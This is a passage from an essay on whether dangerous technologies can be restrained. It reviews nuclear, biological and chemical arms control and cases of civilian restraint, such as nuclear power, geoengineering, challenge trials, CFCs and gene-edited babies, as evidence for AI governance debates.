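In 1946 the United States proposed the first plan for controlling nuclear weapons, the Baruch Plan. It went much further than inspection and would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews scholarly explanations for the plan's failure, one of which is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. On this view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible in 1968 because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both preferred that no more countries get nuclear weapons.

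Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, called safeguards. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate disarmament. All members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

Inspectors concentrate on fuel because it is the hardest part of a bomb to make. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a weapon usually needs about 90 per cent. A country can reach that level by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. It can also use plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and which a reprocessing plant can separate.

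A country declares how much material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. Over each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If nobody has diverted anything, the result should be zero apart from measurement errors. Suppose a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors cannot rely on the accounts alone at such a plant, so they also need cameras, seals and frequent visits.

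Enriching natural uranium to 4 or 5 per cent takes at least two-thirds of the total work of getting to 90 per cent, because that first stage removes most of the unwanted uranium-238. A country with a big civilian enrichment plant is therefore much closer to a bomb than one would guess from the percentages. In 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which tries to keep enrichment and reprocessing equipment from spreading.

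These controls have failed several times. Iraq ran a large secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the agency sought wider powers, including access to undeclared sites, but countries can decline to grant them. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

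Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and France and China stayed out until 1992. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. Even the promise not to spread weapons has limits. Five NATO countries have stored American bombs without owning them, which *Not That Bad* (2023) calls compatible with the letter of the rules but certainly against their spirit.

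So the treaty cannot fully explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) describes three barriers: treaties, American promises to defend allies, and penalties for countries caught trying to get nuclear weapons. It says these barriers will probably be less effective in future. If a German or Japanese government stopped believing the American promise, it would lose its best reason not to build a bomb, and inspectors would have no power beyond reporting the attempt.

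### American and Russian arms limits

Limits on the size of existing arsenals have lasted less well. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen to around 12,000, helped by a series of treaties between Washington and Moscow. The last of these, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, which are long-range weapons ready for use. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*).

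New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to respect the treaty's central limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). Six days after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, though no inspector can check this. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) had warned that expiry would leave the two countries without binding limits, or a replacement under negotiation, for the first time since the early 1970s.

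The United States wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. NTI cites an American estimate that China has a little over 600 warheads, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and is on course for 1,000 by 2030. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the three countries met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement contained no steps towards limits. The next day a Russian deputy foreign minister said there were no grounds yet for early disarmament talks, according to RT's *Рябков* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that the three countries had still not begun negotiations by December.

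### False alarms and luck

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Deterrence explains part of this, but the United States also refrained from using them in Korea and Vietnam, as did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes such cases to a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using these weapons is wrong.

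Errors could still have ended the run of years without nuclear war. Besides the 1962 alarms that Sagan found, there have been at least three serious false alarms. On 9 November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked other sensors, which showed nothing. On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. In January 1995 Russian radar crews picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch, but the message had not reached the crews.

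Someone caught the error in each of these false alarms, so an optimist can count each as a success. But while independent sensors showed that the 1979 alarm was false, much depended on one man's judgement in 1983. Petrov's superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. Nobody knows how likely that was, so we can't tell how much of the good outcome was luck.

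We cannot work out the annual risk of nuclear war from the long peace alone. Suppose control works well in 1,000 worlds, where the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and badly in another 1,000, where it is 1 per cent. After 81 years, about 922 of the safer worlds and 443 of the more dangerous ones would have avoided nuclear war. Historians in all 1,365 would see the same clean record. A historian who at first thought the two kinds of world equally likely should now be only about 68 per cent confident of living in a safer one.

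The record of avoiding nuclear war is also hard to interpret, because a war that killed everybody would leave nobody to record it. People looking back would therefore always find that no such war had happened, however high the risk had been. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, which weakens this effect but does not remove it. Forecasters interviewed by the Open Nuclear Network (2024) disagreed about the risk for familiar reasons. The less worried cited the long success of deterrence and better safety mechanisms, while the more worried cited current wars and the decline of arms control.

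### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969. Advisers had argued that germs were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons, and that proving they worked would give poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. Three years later governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons and came into force in 1975. The convention has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

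The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It soon set up Biopreparat, an organisation that did civilian research as a cover for weapons work and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

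Control of biological weapons failed in three ways in the Soviet Union, which built them, kept them and did not operate them safely. The record on use is better. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, but no confirmed attack by a state or anyone else has reached that scale since. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people.

Inspectors would have struggled to detect a biological weapons programme, because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and the quantities can be small. Negotiators spent years on an inspection agreement until the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Even so, earlier inspections might have forced the Soviet Union to hide more and build less, because inspectors could have asked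 why a supposed vaccine plant needed bomb-filling equipment.

The case also complicates Maas's argument that people undercount restraint, because lists of restraint can include failures that nobody has discovered. A historian writing in 1985 could reasonably have listed the convention as a success. People now know otherwise because of an accident and a few defectors, and another violation may have had neither to expose it. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes.

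### Chemical weapons, inspections and later use

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. In 1925 governments agreed in Geneva not to use it, but they could still make and store it, and many reserved the right to retaliate with it. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Germany secretly developed nerve agents, but the main armies in Europe did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, partly because each side expected retaliation. The Nazis did, however, murder civilians with gas in extermination camps.

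Storing the weapons was dangerous too. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship at Bari in Italy that was secretly carrying mustard gas, and the gas killed more than 80 servicemen. Iraq used gas extensively against Iranian soldiers in the 1980s, and its 1988 gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja killed up to 5,000 people.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter than the Biological Weapons Convention. Members must declare their weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories that handle substances on the treaty's lists. Eight countries together declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. No other treaty has eliminated so large a declared stock of weapons that armies had been prepared to use.

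A country's declared stock may not be all it has. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed more than 1,000 people by most estimates, and handed over 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces then carried out further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Investigators from the treaty organisation identified the government as responsible for several of them, but Russia protected it from punishment in the Security Council. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors look for what his government had hidden. Russia finished destroying its own declared stock in 2017 but, according to Britain, used a Novichok nerve agent in an attempted murder in Salisbury in 2018.

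Chlorine also shows why possession and use need different rules. Cities use it to purify drinking water, so no treaty could sensibly ban it. The convention forbids its use as a weapon, but inspectors can usually establish a violation only after somebody has been gassed.

### Weapons that nobody built

Maas's list of restraint includes some extraordinary weapons. In 1954 the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Isidor Rabi, a member of the government's scientific advisory committee, dismissed it as an advertising stunt. The design was also wasteful. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with the yield to the power of two-thirds. A bomb of 10 gigatons has the yield of 10,000 one-megaton bombs, but it would destroy only

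10,000^(2/3) ≈ 464

times the area that a single one-megaton bomb destroys. Ten thousand separate bombs could destroy over 20 times as much. The Soviet Union did test a 50-megaton bomb in 1961, but it was too heavy to be a practical weapon. As missiles became more accurate, both sides preferred smaller warheads. Horror at Teller's idea may have helped to stop it, but an army had little reason to want the bomb.

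Radiological weapons, which would scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are a similar case. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all worked on what some called "death dust" and then abandoned it. In tests in Utah around 1950, the American army used tantalum-182, which has a half-life of 114 days, so a stockpile would lose nearly 90 per cent of its radioactivity in a year. Intensely radioactive weapons also endangered the people handling them, and making them took up reactor time that could produce plutonium. The superpowers proposed a treaty against such weapons in 1979, but other governments never adopted it. The weapons stayed out of arsenals anyway, which suggests that the military objections were enough to keep them out.

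A few of the abandoned projects have come back. In 1964 the United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile, partly because long-range rockets did the job better and partly because it was hard to find anywhere safe to fly a missile with radioactive exhaust. In October 2025 Russia announced that it had flown one for 14,000 kilometres. The United States also cancelled Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for missile interceptors in orbit, in 1993 and returned to the idea in 2025. A fair count should include both projects as delays, of about sixty and thirty years, and the other unbuilt weapons as unresolved cases.

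### Two readings of the record

People who think that decisive technologies always get built can point to the atomic bomb. The United States built it within a few years of learning that it might be possible, and the Soviet Union followed four years later with the help of spies. Every great power of the time eventually acquired one. The Soviet biological weapons programme also shows that signing a treaty may not stop a government that wants a weapon badly enough.

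But this reading does not explain why so many capable countries never built a bomb. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries (not the same 31 that Bleek lists) acquired the means to produce material for one, and only ten built one. The Mechanize essay, described earlier, allows for restraint where a good substitute exists, and an American promise of protection was such a substitute for Germany and Japan. But governments created that substitute deliberately, so its success is evidence of control. The reading also rests on very few cases. Chemical and biological weapons were seldom decisive against a prepared army, so nuclear weapons are the only clear example of a decisive technology in this group.

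On the opposite reading, people can limit the spread and use of dangerous weapons for decades. This explains why there are nine nuclear powers and not 20, why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since Nagasaki, and why eight countries destroyed 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. But countries enforced these limits with bombing raids and sanctions as well as treaties, and a few states kept weapons that they denied to others. Armies also gave up chemical and biological weapons more easily because they had better ones, and luck may explain a good deal of the nuclear record.

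The second reading fits the evidence better on limiting who has a weapon, since there are as many nuclear powers now as there were around 1990, with North Korea in place of South Africa. It also fits the record on use, though less certainly because of the false alarms. The first reading is stronger on whether anybody builds a decisive weapon, but one government's success is enough to confirm it. A treaty meant to prevent even one nuclear power would have failed completely, although having nine can be a success for a treaty meant to prevent 20.

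## Civilian technologies that were stopped or slowed

Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly with bombing raids and sanctions. Restraints on civilian technologies are usually milder, such as building permits, ethics committees and the disapproval of colleagues. Three examples come from *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Heninger looked for technologies that somebody could have expected to gain from but did not pursue, because the harm would fall mostly on others. Since he selected for restraint, his cases can show that it happens but not how often.

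### Nuclear power

Power companies could profit from reactors, and governments wanted electricity that did not depend on imported fuel. France responded to the 1973 oil crisis with a huge reactor-building programme, which its government announced without a parliamentary debate, and came to get about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. In Italy, voters backed the anti-nuclear side in a 1987 referendum, a year after Chernobyl, and all four of the country's plants had closed by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. In Germany, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010 but reversed that decision after Fukushima and mass protests, and the last reactors shut in April 2023.

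Safety rules ended up keeping new reactors from being built in the United States, although the country never banned nuclear power. Protesters stopped individual plants, such as one near San Francisco in the early 1960s, but they could not win nationally, even after Three Mile Island. Federal regulators, however, kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Between 1978 and 2013, nobody in the country started a reactor that was ever finished. Heninger is unsure whether regulators had no reason to care about costs or whether opponents of nuclear power deliberately used the rules against it.

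### How blocking a technology keeps it expensive

Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. In many industries, each doubling of total output cuts the cost by roughly the same percentage. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, argues that opponents who limit the use of a technology also cut off this learning. The technology stays expensive, so fewer people want it and it is easier to limit.

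Suppose a new power source costs 100 per unit, an established rival costs 50, and each doubling of output lowers the newcomer's cost by 20 per cent. After four doublings it costs

100 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 41,

and it beats the rival. If opposition stops the builders after one doubling, the cost stays at 80. Buyers then have a sound commercial reason to choose the rival.

Reactor costs in the United States and France did fall in this way until about 1970 and then rose. French costs rose much more gently than American ones, but they rose even while France was building dozens of reactors, so blocked learning cannot explain the whole increase. Companies build these enormous projects a few at a time, which gives them far less practice than makers of solar panels get. South Korean reactors cost about a quarter as much to build as American ones, which shows that costs can stay lower.

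### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counteract global warming. The most discussed method is spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Most of that benefit would go to people who had not paid for it. A threatened coastal city could protect itself with sea walls for the same money or less. The largest oil companies could perhaps afford to spray, but they would risk a backlash in their main markets. Large countries have the strongest motive, since each would gain around $10 billion a year net.

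No country has tried solar geoengineering. Climate scientists at first held the idea back by hardly writing about it, and only one or two papers a year appeared before 2006. Then Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay that took it seriously. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

The resistance then shifted to outdoor experiments. According to Heninger, most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so public agencies rarely fund tests, and environmental groups campaign against the few that are proposed. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) mentions two cancelled projects. A British team dropped SPICE in 2012. A Harvard team planned to fly a balloon over Sweden in 2021, without releasing particles, to prepare for an experiment called SCoPEx. It put the flight on hold after objections from Swedish environmental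 groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous Saami people. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

Here the feedback involves evidence more than cost. Opponents object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, and Korzekwa replies that the evidence is missing because they have blocked even small experiments. That is a fair reply, but a balloon carrying a few kilograms of particles could test only how they behave in the stratosphere. It could not show whether years of spraying would shift the monsoon, which is what many of the opponents worry about.

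### Human challenge trials

Nobody ran a human challenge trial for Covid until regulators had approved several vaccines. In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately infect them. An ordinary trial has to wait for some of its thousands of participants to catch the disease, while a challenge trial needs far fewer people and can finish in two months. AI Impacts estimates that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by releasing a Covid vaccine two months sooner. A campaign group found 38,000 people in 166 countries who were willing to be infected.

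Heninger attributes much of this caution to institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether research on people is ethical. Congress created the American system in 1974 after a series of scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Boards have allowed challenge trials for dozens of diseases, including malaria and cholera, so they restrict the method rather than forbid it. But researchers cannot appeal a refusal.

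If a trial leads to a great discovery, the researchers get the credit. If it kills a volunteer, the public also blames the board that approved it. Hardly anyone blames a board for the patients who die because it turned down a useful trial, since nobody knows who they are. Suppose a trial would do as much good if it succeeded as harm if it failed. Society gains on average by approving it whenever the chance of failure, p, is below 50 per cent. A board member who expects all the blame but only a hundredth of the credit will approve only if

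0.01 × (1 − p) > p,

which means a chance of failure below about 1 per cent. The member need not be timid or foolish to turn down nearly every risky trial.

This bias weakens when the people harmed by delay know that it is harming them. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon sped up its reviews. The bias is also useful, because drug companies gain from approvals and a reviewer who shared their incentives would provide little protection. Korzekwa is impressed that regulators can hold back something worth many billions of dollars, and thinks they can do so partly because they don't share in the profits.

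### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Refrigerators and spray cans used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, and a few large companies such as DuPont made good profits from them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicised the warning, and the United States announced a ban on most CFC sprays in 1977. After scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and tightened it in 1990. Members may not trade in the chemicals with non-members, and rich members help poorer ones pay to replace them.

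Harrison cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol would have brought the United States about $3.5 trillion in benefits from prevented skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country had joined. Few treaties require so little self-sacrifice. DuPont also came to support regulation in the 1980s, once it saw that a worldwide limit on CFCs would create a profitable market for substitutes it was well placed to make.

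The threat of a ban helped to produce the substitutes that made the ban easy. DuPont had begun looking for them in the 1970s, stopped around 1980 when further regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986 when it seemed likely. Some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again within about a year. By then the world had phased out almost all production of the banned chemicals, and the ozone layer was slowly recovering.

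### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. It promised discoveries, prizes and later a new industry, but some biologists feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, who was planning to make such a bacterium, asked colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest kinds of work, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

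The Asilomar meeting of February 1975 replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to the danger of each experiment. ORF Middle East credits the meeting with shaping the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their federal grants. Companies did not depend on those grants, but most followed the rules voluntarily.

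Over the next few years, tests showed that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory, and no accident occurred. The institutes began relaxing the rules in 1978, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria. The scientists had wanted to use the technology safely rather than stop it, and a pause of a few months followed by some years of strict rules gave them time to learn how. Under Kelly's method of counting bans, the episode would be a very short postponement.

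### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Many countries soon outlawed cloning human babies. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet nobody there or elsewhere has credibly reported a cloned child. Fear of punishment and disgrace partly explains this, as does the danger of the method, which produced only one lamb, Dolly, from 277 attempts. Few people want a clone badly enough to take such risks.

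Editing the genes of embryos could let parents avoid passing on a disease. Most parents at risk of doing so can already avoid it by having a clinic test their embryos and choose an unaffected one, so they have less reason to use editing. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The same month, Congress stopped the FDA from considering applications to do this.

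In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV, despite a scientific norm against doing so. A third child followed. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court found that he had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison. No one is known to have repeated the experiment in the eight years since. The norm survived this violation, and a few such births do not endanger anyone but the children.

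The norm is now under more pressure. *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (Irish Times, 2026) describes work with base editing, which is often more precise than the older method and may make it possible to engineer embryos. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Unlike He Jiankui, who hid his experiment from the authorities, the company is openly asking them to reconsider.

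### Mirror-image bacteria

The newest attempt at restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that it might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to infect or eat it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it.

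*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) reports that nobody had created a mirror organism by November 2026 and that scientists might be able to in ten to 30 years. No group is known to be trying, although public bodies in the European Union, the United States and China funded mirror-life projects as recently as 2019, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). A conference at the Institut Pasteur in June 2025 concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms. A UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, and two American philanthropic funders have said they will not fund such work, according to ECOticias. The Carnegie Endowment suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises, which could prepare the way for regulation.

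Researchers have given up very little so far by refusing to build mirror organisms. NTI's *Risky Business* finds no practical benefit in building a complete one. Single mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists who issued the warning want that work to continue. But each advance in making these molecules brings a mirror cell a little closer, so the debate has shifted to where research should stop. One possible stopping point is a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, which GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) identifies as a crucial missing step. Another idea is to let companies sell mirror DNA that contains a few genes but nothing close to a whole genome.

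Some scientists doubt the danger. The biochemist David Perrin told Ireland that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. He expects drug-resistant germs to be a much greater threat. Researchers can test parts of this disagreement without making a mirror bacterium, and one British organisation is offering grants for such work. Mirror life is a good example of people trying to escape Collingridge's dilemma by acting early. It is too soon to call their agreement not to build mirror bacteria a success, because nobody has yet been able to build one.

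### Three objections

Sceptics can argue that these technologies were easy to give up, because no particular group stood to gain from them or because something else did the same job. They can also argue that most of the restraints are too recent to judge. The table gives the relevant facts about substitutes and the age of the restraints.

| Technology | Start of restraint | Position in late 2026 | Nearest substitute |
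|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Italy | 1987 | No plants, though the government has proposed a return | Gas and imported electricity |
| Stratospheric geoengineering | Before 2006 | No large-scale use | Cutting emissions, at much higher cost |
| Human challenge trials | 1974 | Allowed case by case | Ordinary trials |
| CFCs | 1977 | Almost entirely phased out | Other coolants and propellants |
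| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | Restraint relaxed from 1978 | None for many experiments |
| Human cloning | 1997 | No confirmed birth | Other fertility treatment |
| Gene-edited babies | 2015 | Three known births, all from one scientist's work | Embryo testing |
| Mirror bacteria | 2024 | Nobody can make them yet | Mirror molecules |

Korzekwa considers the first objection the biggest reason to doubt that the three AI Impacts cases show strong resistance to temptation. It fits geoengineering best, but it also applies to nuclear power, because cleaner air benefits everyone and earns the plant's owner nothing. He is even unsure that a vaccine company would have made much more money by selling two months earlier, because demand was not changing quickly. Heninger thinks it probably would have.

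It fits German nuclear power badly. Harrison reports that the 2010 decision to let reactors run longer offered their owners about €73 billion in extra profit, which they lost within months. The Swedish company Vattenfall alone sought €4.7 billion in compensation. Companies also expected large profits from genetically modified crops and lobbied hard, but by 1999 Europe had in effect stopped approving new ones, and it now grows about 0.05 per cent of the world total. In both cases, though, governments were overruling companies inside their own borders. Overruling a rival government that expects the same profit would be much harder.

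The second objection, which the Mechanize founders also make, is largely right. Nearly every restraint in the table left people another way to get most of what they wanted, though often a worse one. Germany burned more coal than it otherwise would have, and ordinary vaccine trials took longer. DuPont's research also shows that restricting a technology can lead people to develop a substitute. For many experiments, recombinant DNA had no good substitute, and the restraint on it was short.

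These restraints have lasted for different lengths of time. Italy has gone without nuclear power for 36 years and the world without cloned babies for 29, long enough to matter to a generation. The restraint on mirror bacteria is too recent to count for much. Some restraints have already weakened. In 2025, Belgium repealed its law to phase out nuclear power, and a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor geoengineering experiments. Restraints that still hold should count only for the years they have lasted so far, as in a survival estimate.

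### Whether protest made the difference

Protesters appear in many of these stories, and Harrison tried to estimate how much they mattered. His measure is

influence = chance of the outcome with protest − chance without protest.

| Outcome | Estimated influence, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Suspension of SCoPEx | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops | 30 to 50 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10 to 30 |
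| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10 to 30 |
| First national bans on CFCs | 5 to 25 |
| Stricter ozone treaty in 1990 | 1 to 10 |

Harrison discloses having spent only two to five hours on most cases and having taken part in protests about AI. The figures are careful guesses. An influence of 20 percentage points could mean that protest raised the chance of a ban from 10 to 30 per cent, or from 75 to 95 per cent. If protest never backfires, about two-thirds of the bans in the first situation would not have happened without it, compared with about a fifth in the second.

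Timing is often the main evidence that opposition stopped or slowed a project. The Harvard project's advisers suspended the Swedish flight about a month after the Saami Council's letter, so the letter probably mattered. The case of SPICE is less clear. Its team postponed the test before the main protest letter appeared, partly because it expected opposition, and the lead scientist later blamed a conflict of interest over a patent. The US Senate stopped funding the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, in 1971 after more than 30 groups had lobbied against it, but the plane was also over budget and had serious technical problems.

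Harrison looked for technologies that protesters had helped to restrain, so the list leaves out most of their defeats. France, for example, built its reactors despite large anti-nuclear protests. Accidents also make it hard to judge how much protest mattered. Germany's 2011 protests followed Fukushima, and Merkel's government might have closed the reactors even without them, for fear of another accident or of losing the next election. But voters could turn to the Green Party only because earlier protesters had helped to found it. How much protest mattered in Germany therefore depends on whether one imagines the country without the marches of 2011 or without the whole movement since the 1970s.

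The economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues got round this problem by comparing American districts where it rained on the day of the first big Tea Party rallies in 2009 with districts where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home whatever their politics, and the dry districts later voted more Republican. This is good evidence that protest can change politics, but nobody seems to have done a similar study of a campaign against a technology.

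### What the restraint cost

The fact that people can stop a technology does not show that they should. Heninger imagines a United States in which nuclear plants, under better rules, replaced coal for 20 per cent of electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, at $20 less per megawatt-hour. The switch would save $16 billion a year. At the death rates he uses, 25 per billion kilowatt-hours for coal and 0.03 for nuclear power, it would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing gas instead would save about 2,000 lives a year and almost no money.

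The figure for coal fits the past better than the present. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fine particles from American coal plants caused about 43,000 deaths a year among older people between 1999 and 2007, but only about 1,600 in 2020, after many plants had closed or installed filters. Coal still supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity in 2020. Replacing that amount of coal power would therefore have saved around 17,000 lives a year in the early 2000s, but fewer than 2,000 in 2020. Most of the deaths caused by the halt in American reactor building have probably already happened.

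More recently, Germany chose to close about half of its nuclear reactors. Heninger cites a study by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, which found that the closures led to some 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage. The benefits, less waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth about $0.2 billion. Reactors have melted down more often than their engineers predicted, but they have still killed far fewer people than coal.

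Part of the dispute over nuclear rules concerns very small doses of radiation. American regulators have long assumed that risk rises in a straight line from zero. If a dose of 1,000 millisieverts gives a person a 5 per cent chance of a fatal cancer, then 1 millisievert for each of a million people would cause

1,000,000 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000 = 50 deaths.

If there is a safe threshold above 1 millisievert, the same exposure would cause no cancers. This is one reason estimates of the eventual cancer deaths from Fukushima range from zero to a few hundred. Korzekwa's impression is that most scientists do not support the regulators' model, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the regulators to reconsider it. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) defends the existing approach and argues that loosening it undermines nuclear regulation to serve the AI industry, which wants more electricity.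 If the paper is right, some of what looks like waste was necessary for safety.

Holding back challenge trials may have done even more harm, though this is even less certain. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study which found that such trials could have brought Covid vaccines one to eight months earlier and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. Heninger estimates that having vaccines two months earlier would have prevented 90,000 to 110,000 deaths in the United States, assuming deaths were spread evenly over the pandemic, or about 20,000, based on the difference in death rates before and after vaccination.

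Both of Heninger's figures assume that researchers could have been ready to infect volunteers by July 2020. Yet he also reports that growing the virus safely and finding the right dose takes at least eight months, and usually more than a year. Counting from January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in November, the month Pfizer announced its results. To save time, researchers would have had to prepare before the pandemic or prepare less carefully, for instance by exposing volunteers directly to sick patients. Ethics committees therefore probably caused only part of the delay.

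Nobody knows yet whether restraint on geoengineering has done good or harm. Heninger considers the risks of geoengineering much smaller than those of unchecked warming. Skeptical Science warns that it would disrupt rainfall, might damage the ozone layer and would not stop the oceans from growing more acidic. If Heninger is right, most of the harm from restraint is still to come, and governments could avoid much of it by allowing the research now.

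## How belief in inevitability and in a race affects restraint

The belief that a technology is inevitable can help make it so. A country or company that holds back from a useful technology gives up its benefits, and it has less reason to do this if it expects its rivals to build the technology anyway. The rivals may reason the same way, and then everyone builds something they would all have preferred to leave alone.

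### Trust between two rivals

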